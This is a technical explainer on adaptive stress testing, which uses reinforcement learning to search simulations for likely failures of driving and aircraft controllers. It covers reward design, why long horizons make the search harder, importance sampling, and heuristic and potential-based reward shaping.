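# Finding Failures in Long Trajectories Without Heuristic Rewards: Reinforcement Learning Methods and Their Difficulties

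## Failure search as a reinforcement learning problem

Safety validation is the process of checking that a system behaves safely in its intended environment. For a car's driving controller or an aircraft's collision-avoidance software, much of this checking happens in simulation, because real-world tests are slow and can be dangerous. Engineers run the system, vary what happens around it, and look for runs that end in failure. Mature systems seldom fail, so random variation wastes nearly all of the computing on runs without failures. If a failure occurs once in a million ordinary runs, engineers who sample at random from those runs will need about a million to see one failure.

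An alternative is to train a second program, the solver, as an adversary. The solver chooses what happens around the system under test and learns by trial and error which choices make the system fail. This is reinforcement learning, and the numerical score the solver learns from is the reward. Often the solver finds out only at the end of a run whether it succeeded. Researchers call such a reward sparse, and they call the task a hard-exploration problem when the reward does not guide the solver to its first success. A designer can add a heuristic reward, a hand-made measure of progress such as the distance between a car and a pedestrian, but a good measure may not exist, and the one chosen may mislead the solver. Much of the work on doing without heuristic rewards dates from 2018 to 2021 and builds on a single formulation, adaptive stress testing (AST), which uses reinforcement learning to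 search for the most likely failure. Engineers first applied AST to aircraft collision avoidance in 2015, and *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of it.

### A car and a pedestrian at a crosswalk

The standard example comes from *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019; first presented in 2018). A car approaches a crosswalk on an otherwise empty two-lane road while a pedestrian crosses. The system under test is the car's controller, a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model, which is a formula for following traffic. The controller holds 25 mph on a clear road and treats the closest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle ahead, so it brakes. It ignores anyone still on the kerb. Its only information about the pedestrian comes from noisy sensor readings smoothed by a filter.

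At each time step the solver picks six numbers: two for the pedestrian's acceleration (along the road and across it), two for the error in the car's measurement of the pedestrian's position, and two for the error in the measured velocity. Together these six numbers make up one disturbance, which many papers call an action, the usual term in reinforcement learning.

The state is the simulator's full condition at one moment, including positions, velocities and the filter's stored values. The solver's policy is a rule that maps each state to a disturbance, or to a probability distribution from which the solver draws one. A rollout is one simulated run from the start state. It ends at a failure or at the horizon T, the maximum number of decisions. The trajectory is the sequence of states and disturbances in a rollout, and the return is the sum of the rewards collected.

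The horizon is measured in decisions, not seconds. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) simulated the same five seconds at the crosswalk once with 50 decisions and once with 100, so the solver had to choose 300 numbers in the first case and 600 in the second.

In the version of the scene in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021), the car starts 55 m from the crosswalk at 11.2 m/s. The pedestrian starts 1.9 m from the centre of the car's lane and walks at 1.0 m/s. If the car doesn't brake, it reaches the crosswalk in about 4.9 seconds. By then, a pedestrian who kept walking would be 3 m past the centre of the lane, so the solver has to delay the pedestrian, corrupt the measurements, or both to cause a collision.

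The user decides what counts as a failure. The failure set E contains the states that qualify, which might be collisions only or near misses as well. In aviation the usual event is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The choice of E affects whether the search finds useful failures. In the original crosswalk experiments, Koren and colleagues put every collision into E, and in two of their three starting configurations the solvers returned collisions that were the pedestrian's fault, which gave the car's designer nothing to fix. The other configuration exposed a real defect in the controller, which did not respond to people about to step off the kerb. Koren and colleagues suggest restricting E to collisions for which the car is responsible, but that requires a formal model of responsibility on the road.

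### Three tasks that need different methods

"Finding failures" can mean several things. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for a whole sequence of disturbances, $p(\mathbf{x})$ for its probability under a model of the real environment, and $f(\mathbf{x})$ for the run it produces. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish these tasks:

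- Falsification: find any $\mathbf{x}$ such that $f(\mathbf{x})$ ends in E.
- Most-likely-failure analysis: among all $\mathbf{x}$ for which $f(\mathbf{x})$ ends in E, find the one with the largest $p(\mathbf{x})$.
- Failure probability estimation: compute $P_{\text{fail}}$, the probability that $f(\mathbf{x})$ ends in E when the environment draws $\mathbf{x}$ from $p$.

A method that does one of these well may be useless for another. Falsification alone can return absurd failures, because in many domains some failure is always reachable. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. No controller could avoid that crash, so testers learn little about the controller from finding it. Researchers therefore look for likely failures, which requires a probability model of the disturbances, built from data or expert judgement.

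The probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of each other failure, as Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*. It does not bound the total probability of failure. Suppose the most likely failing run has probability one in a million. If it is the only failing run, the system fails once in a million runs. If there are also a million others, each with probability one in a hundred million, the system fails about once in a hundred runs, but the search returns the same result.

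Estimating the probability of failure therefore requires many different failures and a way to correct for how they were found. The usual method is importance sampling, which draws disturbances from an altered distribution that produces failures more often, then weights each failure by the ratio of its original probability to its altered one. The altered distribution must be able to produce every failure that has a positive probability under the original. A solver that has settled on one high-scoring failure does not meet this condition. *Black Box Safety Validation*, the Stanford AI Lab's plain-language companion to the survey, accordingly recommends reinforcement learning, optimisation and path planning for the two search tasks, and importance sampling for estimating the probability.

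The division is by goal, and some later work pursues several goals together. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) fit a statistical approximation of the system's behaviour and use it to search for failures, including the most likely one, and to estimate the probability of failure.

### The objective and the reward

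AST addresses the search for the most likely failure. Let $s_t$ be the state at step $t$ and $x_t$ the disturbance that the solver chooses there. If the probability of a disturbance depends only on the current state, the probability of a run with $n$ decisions is a product, and the task is

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{n-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{n-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_n \in E, \; n \le T.$$

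Reinforcement learning needs a reward at each step, not a product with a constraint attached. The AST reward is

$$R(s_t, x_t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s_t \in E \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{if } s_t \notin E,\ t < T \\ -\alpha & \text{if } s_t \notin E,\ t \ge T \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is a very large number, infinite in the theoretical version. The middle line is the likelihood term. A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0, and the term works as a fine that grows as the disturbance becomes less probable.

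The reward recovers the objective because logarithms turn products into sums. For a run that ends in failure after $n$ decisions, the return is

$$\log p(x_0 \mid s_0) + \dots + \log p(x_{n-1} \mid s_{n-1}) = \log \prod_{t=0}^{n-1} p(x_t \mid s_t).$$

Because the logarithm is an increasing function, the failing run with the highest return is also the most probable failing run. The penalty enforces the constraint if $\alpha$ is large enough to give every run that misses E a lower return than this one.

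Several of the papers print the likelihood term with the wrong sign. Koren and Kochenderfer write it as −log P, which would reward improbable disturbances. This is a notational slip, since their prose describes the term correctly and the reward they ran penalises unusual disturbances. The formulation paper by Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer contains an equivalent slip, and the survey by Corso and colleagues contains another. The 2021 paper by Koren and colleagues prints the term correctly.

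Implementations depart from the formula in ways that affect what "most likely" means. The penalty has to be finite, because an average that includes minus infinity is itself minus infinity, and a learner could not distinguish a policy that finds a collision half the time from one that never does.

A discount factor below 1 shrinks later rewards relative to earlier ones. Lee and colleagues set the factor to 1, which the argument about logarithms requires. The original crosswalk paper used 0.99 for its neural-network solver, so a penalty 50 steps into the run counts for only about 61 per cent of the same penalty at the start.

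The largest departure is in the likelihood term. The crosswalk papers model each disturbance as a draw from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, so that on average the pedestrian holds course and the sensors are accurate. Because these disturbances are continuous, $p$ is a density and can exceed 1. It does so at the centre of the narrow distributions that Koren and colleagues chose, where its logarithm is therefore positive, so a solver could raise its return by postponing the collision.

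The crosswalk papers avoid this by using the Mahalanobis distance $M$ instead, which measures how far a disturbance lies from the average one in units of its normal spread. Koren and Kochenderfer use −M as the reward at each step, and the original crosswalk paper uses −log(1 + M). The Gaussian log-probability falls with the square of M, so both rewards can rank runs differently from the Gaussian model. For example, under that model, a two-step run with distances 1 and 1 is about 2.7 times as likely as one with distances 2 and 0. The −M reward scores the two runs equally, and −log(1 + M) gives the less likely run a higher score. The "most likely failures" in these experiments are therefore most likely according to a substitute measure, which usually matches the model on which disturbances are unusual but can rank two failures in the wrong order.

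### A three-step example

An example with invented numbers makes the mechanism easier to check. The horizon is three decisions, and at each step the pedestrian keeps pace (probability 0.90), slows down (0.09) or turns back (0.01). Suppose $\alpha$ is 10,000 and the three runs below end as shown.

| Disturbances | Outcome | Probability of the run | Sum of logs | Final reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
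| keep, keep, keep | no collision | 0.729 | −0.32 | −10,000 | −10,000.32 |
| keep, turn back, turn back | collision | 0.00009 | −9.32 | 0 | −9.32 |
| keep, keep, slow | collision | 0.0729 | −2.62 | 0 | −2.62 |

The safe run is about 8,000 times as probable as the collision in which the pedestrian turns back, but it scores far worse because the penalty far outweighs the other terms. The scores of the two collisions differ only in the likelihood term, so the more probable collision scores higher. If the sign of that term were reversed, the collisions would score +9.32 and +2.62, and the solver would search for the least probable collision.

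The penalty must also be large enough. With $\alpha$ at 5, the safe run would score −5.32, higher than the unlikely collision, so a solver choosing between only these two runs would pick the one without a crash. The required penalty grows with the horizon, since a longer run can accumulate more negative reward before it fails.

Now suppose the solver has seen neither collision, only safe runs. Each carries the same penalty of 10,000, so the runs differ only in the likelihood term, which is highest when the pedestrian walks at a steady pace throughout. A run in which the pedestrian slows down and the car narrowly misses therefore scores lower than an uneventful crossing. Koren and Kochenderfer identify this as the central difficulty because a mature system fails only after a series of unlikely disturbances, so the reward at each step may lead the solver away from failures. Implementations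 often counter this with a heuristic term based on the distance between car and pedestrian at the end of the run.

### Black-box access

The solver may have very little information about the system it is testing. White-box methods such as formal verification use a mathematical description of the system and can sometimes prove that no failure exists, but they are difficult to apply to large systems. A black-box solver needs much less information. It can run the simulator and detect whether a failure occurred, but it cannot read the internal state. AST needs the simulator to provide only three functions.

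- Initialise resets the simulator to a given start state.
- Step applies one disturbance, advances the simulation by one time step, and returns the probability of that disturbance together with a flag that shows whether the new state is in E.
- IsTerminal returns true if the state is in E or the run has reached the horizon.

This interface has remained in use. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) presents it in the same form, and *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) still builds on a reset function and a step function.

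The term "black box" is not quite accurate, because somebody has to supply the probabilities. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) distinguishes the system under test, which is a black box, from the simulator around it, which is a grey box that outputs the probability, the failure flag and a few other quantities. Solvers also differ in their inputs. In the original crosswalk experiments, the neural-network solver used the pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car, whereas the tree-search solver used neither.

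A policy, defined above as a rule that picks a disturbance from the state, can still be used when the state is hidden, because the disturbances account for all the randomness in the simulator. The start state and the first disturbance determine the second state, that state and the next disturbance determine the third, and so on. The list of past disturbances therefore identifies the current state exactly, even though the solver never sees it. The solver can also return to any earlier state by resetting the simulator and replaying the disturbances that led to it.

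Lee and colleagues needed this trick because the aircraft software they tested, prototypes of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X, came as a compiled program that did not expose its state. At each step, their solver chose a seed for the simulator's random number generator, and the seed determined the disturbance. The list of seeds took the place of the state.

The substitution fails if the simulator contains randomness that the solver does not control, because the same list can lead to different states. It also discards information. Two different histories may leave the car and the pedestrian in almost the same positions, but a solver given only the histories cannot directly detect this, and what it learns from one may not carry over to the other. The three-step example has 3 histories after one decision, 9 after two and 27 after three.

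## Why longer trajectories make failures harder to find

The number of histories in the crosswalk example triples with every decision, so a run of 50 decisions has about 7 × 10²³ of them. This growth is the best-known reason long runs are hard to search. Search is also harder because disturbances cancel each other, the solver has to learn about many decisions from a single result, and statistical corrections build up. These problems grow at different rates, and engineers can remove some of them without shortening the run.

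### The combination lock

Researchers often study long horizons with a combination lock, an artificial task in which the solver makes T binary choices and only one sequence opens the lock. A random run succeeds with probability $2^{-T}$, which is 1/1024 at T = 10, about one in a million at T = 20 and about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ at T = 50. A simulator completing a million runs per second would need about 36 years, on average, to open the 50-choice lock once.

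Learning doesn't help here, because every wrong sequence produces the same result. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove this for deterministic problems with $T$ steps and $A$ options at each step. For any reinforcement learning algorithm, there is such a problem where it needs at least $T(\lceil A^T/2 \rceil - 1)$ simulator steps to have an even chance of finding the best sequence. Trying sequences one after another needs at most $T\lceil A^T/2 \rceil$ steps for the same chance, so in the worst case a learning algorithm saves at most $T$ steps, the length of one sequence.

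*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the difficulty of learning over long horizons to this exponential growth in possible solutions. But the number of sequences alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Suppose the lock clicks after each correct choice and a wrong choice ends the run. Each unsuccessful run then reveals one answer, so the solver needs at most 51 runs to open a lock with 50 choices, even though this lock has as many sequences as the silent one. The number of sequences that succeed also matters. If only 10 of the 50 choices affect the outcome, a random run opens even the silent lock with probability 1/1024.

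Without a heuristic reward, a failure search resembles the silent lock because the failure flag doesn't change until a collision occurs. The resemblance is closer when a smaller share of disturbance sequences end in failure, and in a mature system that share is very small.

### Smaller time steps

An engineer can lengthen a run without changing its duration, by dividing the same seconds into more steps. Random disturbances then tend to cancel each other. Suppose the solver draws the pedestrian's acceleration independently at each step from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 m/s². In five seconds with a time step of $dt$ there are $5/dt$ draws, and each changes the velocity by the acceleration times $dt$. The variance of the total change in velocity is

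$$\frac{5}{dt} \times dt^2 = 5\,dt,$$

so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{5\,dt}$. With a time step of 0.1 s this is 0.71 m/s, and a gain of at least 2 m/s in a given direction has a probability of about 0.0023. With a time step of 0.05 s the standard deviation is 0.5 m/s and the probability is about 0.00003. Twice as many decisions have made the same manoeuvre about 74 times as rare.

The likelihood term also changes. The most probable way to gain 2 m/s in five seconds is a steady acceleration of 0.4 m/s². Compared with no acceleration, this lowers the log-probability by 0.08 at each step, or by 4 over 50 steps and 8 over 100. Relative to an undisturbed run, the same walk becomes about 55 times less likely just because the simulator divides the five seconds into 100 steps instead of 50.

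Both effects depend on the spread of the disturbance at each step staying the same. If the engineer multiplies the standard deviation by √2 when halving the time step, the final velocity has the same distribution as before and the penalty for the steady acceleration is 4 again. The cancellation therefore comes from an easily made modelling error, not from the length of the run. Koren and Kochenderfer doubled the horizon at the crosswalk by halving the time step but do not report the spread at either setting, so cancellation may account for part of the extra difficulty they found.

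### One result for many decisions

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which decisions in a run produced its result. In their simplest form, policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, raise the probability of every disturbance in a run that scored well and lower it for every disturbance in a run that scored badly. If the pedestrian's pause at step 30 caused a collision, the other 49 disturbances get the same increase as the pause. It takes many runs for these errors to average out.

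In a longer run, a single final reward affects more decisions at once, without any sign of which one mattered. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language-model agents, cautions against predicting how noise grows from the horizon alone, for example by assuming that noise doubles when the horizon doubles. No such formula holds in general, because the variance of the learning signal also depends on how the decisions correlate, on the baseline that the learner subtracts from each return, and on which trajectories the policy produces.

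Discounting reduces the weight of distant rewards, and this loss is easier to calculate. With a discount factor of 0.99, which Koren and Kochenderfer also used, a reward keeps 61 per cent of its weight after 50 steps, 37 per cent after 100 and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000. A factor of 1 removes the loss but exposes the learner to the full noise of distant rewards.

Other algorithms estimate the value of each choice, meaning the return the learner can expect after making it. Temporal-difference learning, the usual technique, corrects each estimate using the estimate from one step later. As a result, both errors and information about the final reward travel back through the run one step at a time.

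*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) measured this build-up on combination locks with 256 to 4,096 states. A correct choice moved the learner one state forward, a wrong choice sent it back to the first state, and every step before the goal gave a reward of -1. The learner used recorded data that covered the whole lock evenly, so it did not need to explore. Even so, as the lock grew, performance fell faster with one-step updates than with updates spanning 64 steps. For the longest lock, 64-step updates reduce the chain of corrections from about 4,096 to 64.

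The two learners fitted their immediate targets about equally well, but the one-step learner's values were much further from the true ones, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all. Park and colleagues suspect that the same build-up of errors explains their results on four simulated robot tasks, where none of four standard algorithms solved every task, even with a billion recorded steps.

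Longer updates evaluate a choice partly by what the recorded run did next, so they work well only if the next steps were close to the best ones. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) reports a test on a similar lock with corrupted data. The one-step learner's error again rose sharply with the horizon, but corruption did not affect it, while any corruption made the 64-step learner diverge. A solver that has not yet caused a failure has only unsuccessful runs to learn from, so its data is closer to the corrupted case than to the clean one.

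### The likelihood term before the first failure

Before the first failure, only the likelihood term varies between runs, as the three-step example showed, and this misleading signal can grow larger in a longer run. Suppose a solver starts by picking the three actions in that example equally often, with probabilities of 0.90 for keeping pace, 0.09 for slowing down, and 0.01 for turning back under the likelihood model. Its average likelihood reward is −2.37 per step, compared with −0.11 for keeping pace. By learning to make the pedestrian keep pace at every step, the solver can raise its return by about 113 over 50 steps and about 227 over 100.

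The improvement makes the first failure harder to reach. Suppose a collision occurs only if the pedestrian slows down at five particular steps. The untrained solver does this in one run out of 243. Once training has reduced the probability of slowing down to 5 per cent at each step, the solver does it in about one run out of 3.2 million.

Dropping the likelihood term until a failure turns up would stop this, but the reward would then be flat and give the solver nothing to guide its search. Learners can also retreat into safe behaviour without a likelihood term. *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes an experiment called RAGEN, in which language-model agents that received feedback only at the end of an episode settled into repetitive, safe actions. The survey treats this as evidence from one study, not as a general law.

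### Products of importance weights

Estimating the probability of failure has a horizon problem of its own. Without importance sampling, the number of runs depends on how rare failures are. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the requirement for a relative error below $r$ as

$$N > \frac{1 - P_{\text{fail}}}{P_{\text{fail}}\, r^2}.$$

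For a failure probability of one in a billion and a relative error of 10 per cent, that is about 10¹¹ runs.

Importance sampling reduces this number, but its correction for a whole run is a product with one factor per decision, where $q$ is the altered distribution:

$$w = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{p(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The average weight is 1, and the second moment, the average squared weight, measures how unevenly the runs count. If the factors are independent and each has a second moment of 1.1, their product has a second moment of $1.1^T$, which is about 117 at T = 50 and about 13,800 at T = 100. Dividing the number of runs by this second moment gives a rough estimate of the equivalent number of equally weighted runs. For 10,000 weighted runs, that is about 85 at T = 50 and less than one at T = 100.

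A factor of 1.1 requires only a very small change, such as shifting the mean of a single Gaussian disturbance by 0.31 standard deviations or shifting each of the six numbers at the crosswalk by 0.13.

This growth is not inevitable. An estimate of the failure probability uses only the weights of runs that fail, which can be nearly equal even when the other weights vary enormously. If $q$ drew only failures, each in proportion to its original probability, every failing run would have the same weight and the estimate would have zero variance at any horizon. Constructing that distribution requires already knowing the failures, but estimators can be designed to approximate it. This is difficult for a distribution over whole trajectories because it gains dimensions with every decision, so Corso and colleagues learn one that depends on the current state.

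### A fixed simulation budget

A million simulator steps allow 20,000 runs of 50 decisions, 10,000 runs of 100, or 1,000 runs of 1,000. This loss is only proportional to length, so it is mild compared with the others, but it multiplies with them. In a million steps, the combination lock opens about 98 times on average at T = 10, but only 0.05 times at T = 20. The smaller number of runs accounts for a factor of 2 in that drop, and the lower chance of success per run accounts for a factor of 1,024.

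Engineers can save steps by choosing a shorter horizon, but they then miss every failure that takes longer to develop. *What makes math problems hard for reinforcement learning* (2024) describes the same trade-off in a group theory problem, where the learner has to simplify an algebraic description through permitted moves. The learner used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a neural-network policy in small steps. Koren and Kochenderfer also used PPO for their neural-network solver. PPO can never solve a case that needs more moves than the horizon allows, but an unnecessarily long horizon can slow training considerably. The fixed-horizon experiments used horizons of 200 and 400 moves. A horizon that is too short does more harm in safety testing, because testers may take the absence of failures as evidence that the system is safe.

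### Whether length itself is the cause

The lock with clicks already suggests that length is not enough to make a search hard. Laidlaw and colleagues turn that suspicion into a measurement, which they define through a simple procedure. At the current step the procedure tries every sequence of the next $k$ choices, completes each one with $m$ random runs, and averages the returns. It then fixes the first choice of the best sequence and moves to the next step. The total cost in simulator steps is

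$$T^2 A^k m = T^2 A^{\,k + \log_A m}.$$

The effective horizon is the smallest value of $k + \log_A m$ that gives the procedure at least a 50% chance of finding the best policy. It replaces T in the exponent of the worst-case formula, so a long task is feasible if its effective horizon is small.

Laidlaw and colleagues apply this measure to tasks that differ only in their rewards. If only one sequence earns a reward, as in the silent lock, the effective horizon is about T. If every correct choice earns a reward of 1, the effective horizon stays nearly constant as the task gets longer, whether the task gives those rewards immediately or as one sum at the end.

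The result for the delayed sum is surprising because the learner gets no feedback until the run ends. A lock with 50 binary choices, where the final score is the number of correct choices, shows why it holds. A correct first choice raises the average score by 1, whatever happens later. If the procedure tries each option in 400 runs, making all later choices at random, chance shifts the difference between the two averages by only about 0.25, so the procedure rarely picks the wrong option. All 50 steps then require 40,000 runs, compared with about 10¹⁵ for a lock that rewards only the full correct sequence.

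Delaying the final score therefore adds little difficulty when the score is graded. A failure flag has only two values, so the difficulty depends on how often a random continuation of the run ends in failure. In the lock where 10 of the 50 choices matter, the effective horizon is about 10, apart from a logarithmic term. Extra decisions make a search exponentially harder if each one makes failure rarer by some factor under random disturbances, but they add little more than simulation time if they leave that frequency unchanged.

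Laidlaw and colleagues tested the effective horizon on 155 deterministic tasks from video games and grid worlds, with horizons from 10 to 200. PPO found the best policy within five million training steps in 95 of them. Across those 95 tasks, the bound from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of training steps PPO needed. The correlation was 0.24 for the worst-case formula, which uses only T and the number of options. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ training steps. The effective horizon of that task is at most 10.2, and PPO solved it in under 1.5 million training steps.

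These results apply only partly to failure search. An AST simulator is deterministic once the solver has chosen the disturbances, which fits the theory, but the disturbances at the crosswalk are continuous and the theory covers only discrete choices. Calculating the effective horizon also requires a complete table of the system's states, which nobody has for a black box. The effective horizon can explain afterward why a search was hard, but testers can't use it to decide in advance how many runs to do.

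A search can also be hard when the trajectories are very short. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a task with only two decisions, in which the learner knows how the states change but not the reward, which depends on $d$ unknown numbers. If the learner sees a reward after each decision, existing algorithms come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return after roughly $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ runs. If it sees only the total at the end, the number of runs that any algorithm needs grows exponentially with $d$. The horizon is 2 in both cases, so the gap comes entirely from the missing feedback.

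### Bounds that barely grow with the horizon

Some theoretical results appear to remove the horizon problem altogether. In 2018 Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of runs an algorithm needs in the worst case must grow at least in proportion to the horizon. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, refuted this with an algorithm for which the number of runs grows only logarithmically with T. Their algorithm takes exponential computing time. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, found one that runs in polynomial time and needs, apart from constants and logarithms, about

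$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{S^2 A}{\varepsilon}$$

runs, where S is the number of states, A the number of choices at each step and $\varepsilon$ the permitted shortfall from the best average return. The horizon appears only inside the logarithms.

The theorems assume that the numbers of states and choices are finite, that the learner can tell which state it is in, and that the same rules govern every step. They also assume that rewards are never negative and add up to at most 1 in each run. The bounds are on the number of runs, not simulator steps, so doubling the horizon still doubles the number of steps in each run.

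Whether these results help a black-box search depends on the number of states. When the solver knows only its own past disturbances, every history is a separate state, so 50 binary choices produce about 10¹⁵ states in which the solver must make a decision. With that many states, the bound of Zhang and colleagues is at least as large as the number of runs needed to try every sequence. The theorems still hold, but S now grows exponentially with T. Chen and colleagues prove a bound for rewards that arrive only at the end, and it has the same problem. It grows with the cube of the horizon multiplied by coverability, which measures how widely the states reached by different policies are spread. In a tree of histories, each sequence ends in its own state, so coverability reaches $A^T$.

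A solver that can read the positions and velocities has an easier problem, because many histories lead to nearly the same scene. Dividing the position and speed of the car and of the pedestrian into 20 levels each gives 160,000 states, however many decisions the run contains. The bounds are more useful in this setting, but with three possible disturbances and $\varepsilon$ = 0.5, the formula still gives about 150 billion runs, and the count of states leaves out the memory of the car's sensor filter. Practical searches can need far fewer runs than this worst-case guarantee, but the number is too large to help anyone plan a test.

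The other assumptions also cause problems. If the rules change during the run, as when a traffic light follows a clock that isn't part of the state, the leading term again grows in proportion to T. The AST reward also breaks the condition on rewards because it consists of penalties. Someone could shift and rescale the returns to lie between 0 and 1, but with a penalty of 10,000 this would shrink the difference between the two collisions in the three-step example from 6.7 to 0.00067. The learner would need an $\varepsilon$ below that to tell them apart, which makes $1/\varepsilon^2$ larger than two million. The bounds are therefore much better suited to a search for any failure, with a reward of 1 for finding one, than to a search for the most likely failure.

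### Robot tasks with ten times the horizon

In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026) took standard tasks from ManiSkill, a set of simulated exercises for robot arms, and made the horizon ten times as long. This imitates robots that issue commands more often or need longer sequences of movements. They trained PPO on four of these longer tasks with a fixed number of simulator steps.

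PPO's average success rate was 0.0 per cent at the checkpoint set for each task and 7.2 per cent over the whole of training. A second version of PPO received hints from OpenVLA, a pretrained model that proposes robot movements from camera images and a written instruction. With hints on at most a fifth of the steps, the rates rose to 40.3 and 37.6 per cent. This OpenVLA model could complete about 40 per cent of tasks by itself. Hints from a weaker version, which completed about 10 per cent, raised the success rate at the checkpoint to only 8.3 per cent.

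The experiment shows that a standard algorithm can fail almost completely on long tasks that can be learned within the same budget. Because it compares different methods at the longer horizon rather than the same method at both lengths, it does not measure how much of PPO's failure the extra steps caused. It also concerns learning to complete tasks rather than finding failures. A pretrained model can guide a robot towards a known goal, such as picking up a cube, but a solver looking for an unknown defect in a driving controller usually has no such guidance.

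## Heuristic rewards and their defects

A heuristic reward is a term that a designer adds to the reward because they expect it to rise as a run gets closer to failure, although the task doesn't require it. The original crosswalk experiments relied on one to guide the solver before it found a failure. In AST, the failure set E and the probability model $p$ define the task. If the designer deletes the heuristic reward, the most probable failing run is still the correct answer, and the solver loses only guidance.

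Other components of a reward can look similar but have a different origin:

- The likelihood term belongs to the task. Without it, the solver would look for any failure instead of the most likely one.
- A specification-based reward follows by fixed rules from the formula that defines failure. The engineer writes the formula, and a program turns it into a score.
- A learned reward comes from data, for example from a model that predicts failures after training on earlier runs. The survey by Corso and colleagues mentions neural networks and support vector machines as possible scores for finding control systems that fail to settle.

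Language models can also write rewards. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) treats its generated rewards as heuristics and warns that a bonus given at every step can favour longer runs. In a failure search, such a bonus would encourage the solver to postpone the collision.

### The crosswalk heuristic

In the crosswalk experiments, a run that reaches the horizon without a collision receives the final reward

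$$-\alpha - \beta\, d_T,$$

where $d_T$ is the distance between the car and the pedestrian at the end of the run. Koren and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10,000 and $\beta$ to 1,000 per metre. They added the distance so that early runs would end with the pedestrian closer to the car, which they say makes the solver converge faster.

A failing run never receives this penalty, so $\beta$ does not affect the order of the failures. Nor can $\beta$ raise a safe run above the best failure, because the distance only lowers a safe run's return. With or without the heuristic, $\alpha$ only has to exceed the likelihood penalties of the most likely failure. In the original experiments, the collisions scored between −161 and −1.7, so an $\alpha$ of 10,000 was ample.

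This argument applies to single runs, but a solver in training compares policies, which may cause a collision only some of the time. Suppose one policy causes a collision in 70 per cent of its runs, and in the rest the car drives past and ends up 30 m from the pedestrian. Ignoring the small likelihood term, its average return is −0.3 × 40,000 = −12,000. A second policy never causes a collision but always leaves the pedestrian 1 m from the car, so its return is −11,000 and the heuristic ranks it higher. The optimum is unchanged, but a solver that improves its policy in small steps could settle on the harmless one.

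### Final distance and closest approach

The final distance between the car and the pedestrian is also a poor measure of how close a run came to a collision. In one run, the car brakes correctly and stops, and the pedestrian stands 1 m in front of it until the end. This run scores −11,000. In another, which lasts five seconds, the car doesn't brake, misses the pedestrian by 0.3 m at the halfway point, and drives on at 11.2 m/s. It ends 28 m away and scores about −38,000, even though it would have hit a slightly slower pedestrian. The solver therefore learns to imitate the first run, in which the car behaved correctly.

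One repair is to use the closest approach during the run, which the survey by Corso and colleagues calls miss distance. The near miss then scores 0.3 m and the stopped car 1 m, which is the right order. But a pedestrian who walks to within 0.2 m of the stopped car would rank ahead of both. Distance does not account for speed, so either version can lead the solver to collisions that the car could not have prevented. The closest approach also depends on the whole run, so the state must include the smallest distance so far.

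### Potential-based shaping

Designers can add guidance in a way that provably leaves the best policies unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, a function that gives each state a number, and adds the following term to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

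where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At the crosswalk, $\Phi$ could be minus the distance between car and pedestrian, so that an approach earns a reward and a retreat costs one.

The proof is short. Over a run of $n$ steps, each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0).$$

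The start state doesn't depend on the policy, so $\Phi(s_0)$ shifts every return equally. The other term vanishes in an endless run if $\gamma < 1$ and $\Phi$ is bounded. In a finite run the designer has to remove it, usually by setting $\Phi$ to zero in every final state. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same, even for partly trained policies.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward for transitions can make a worse policy optimal in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task. They traced known bugs in reward design to this cause. In one case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on each lap. Similarly, a pedestrian rewarded for each step towards the car, and not penalized for stepping back, could collect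 reward by stepping back and forth.

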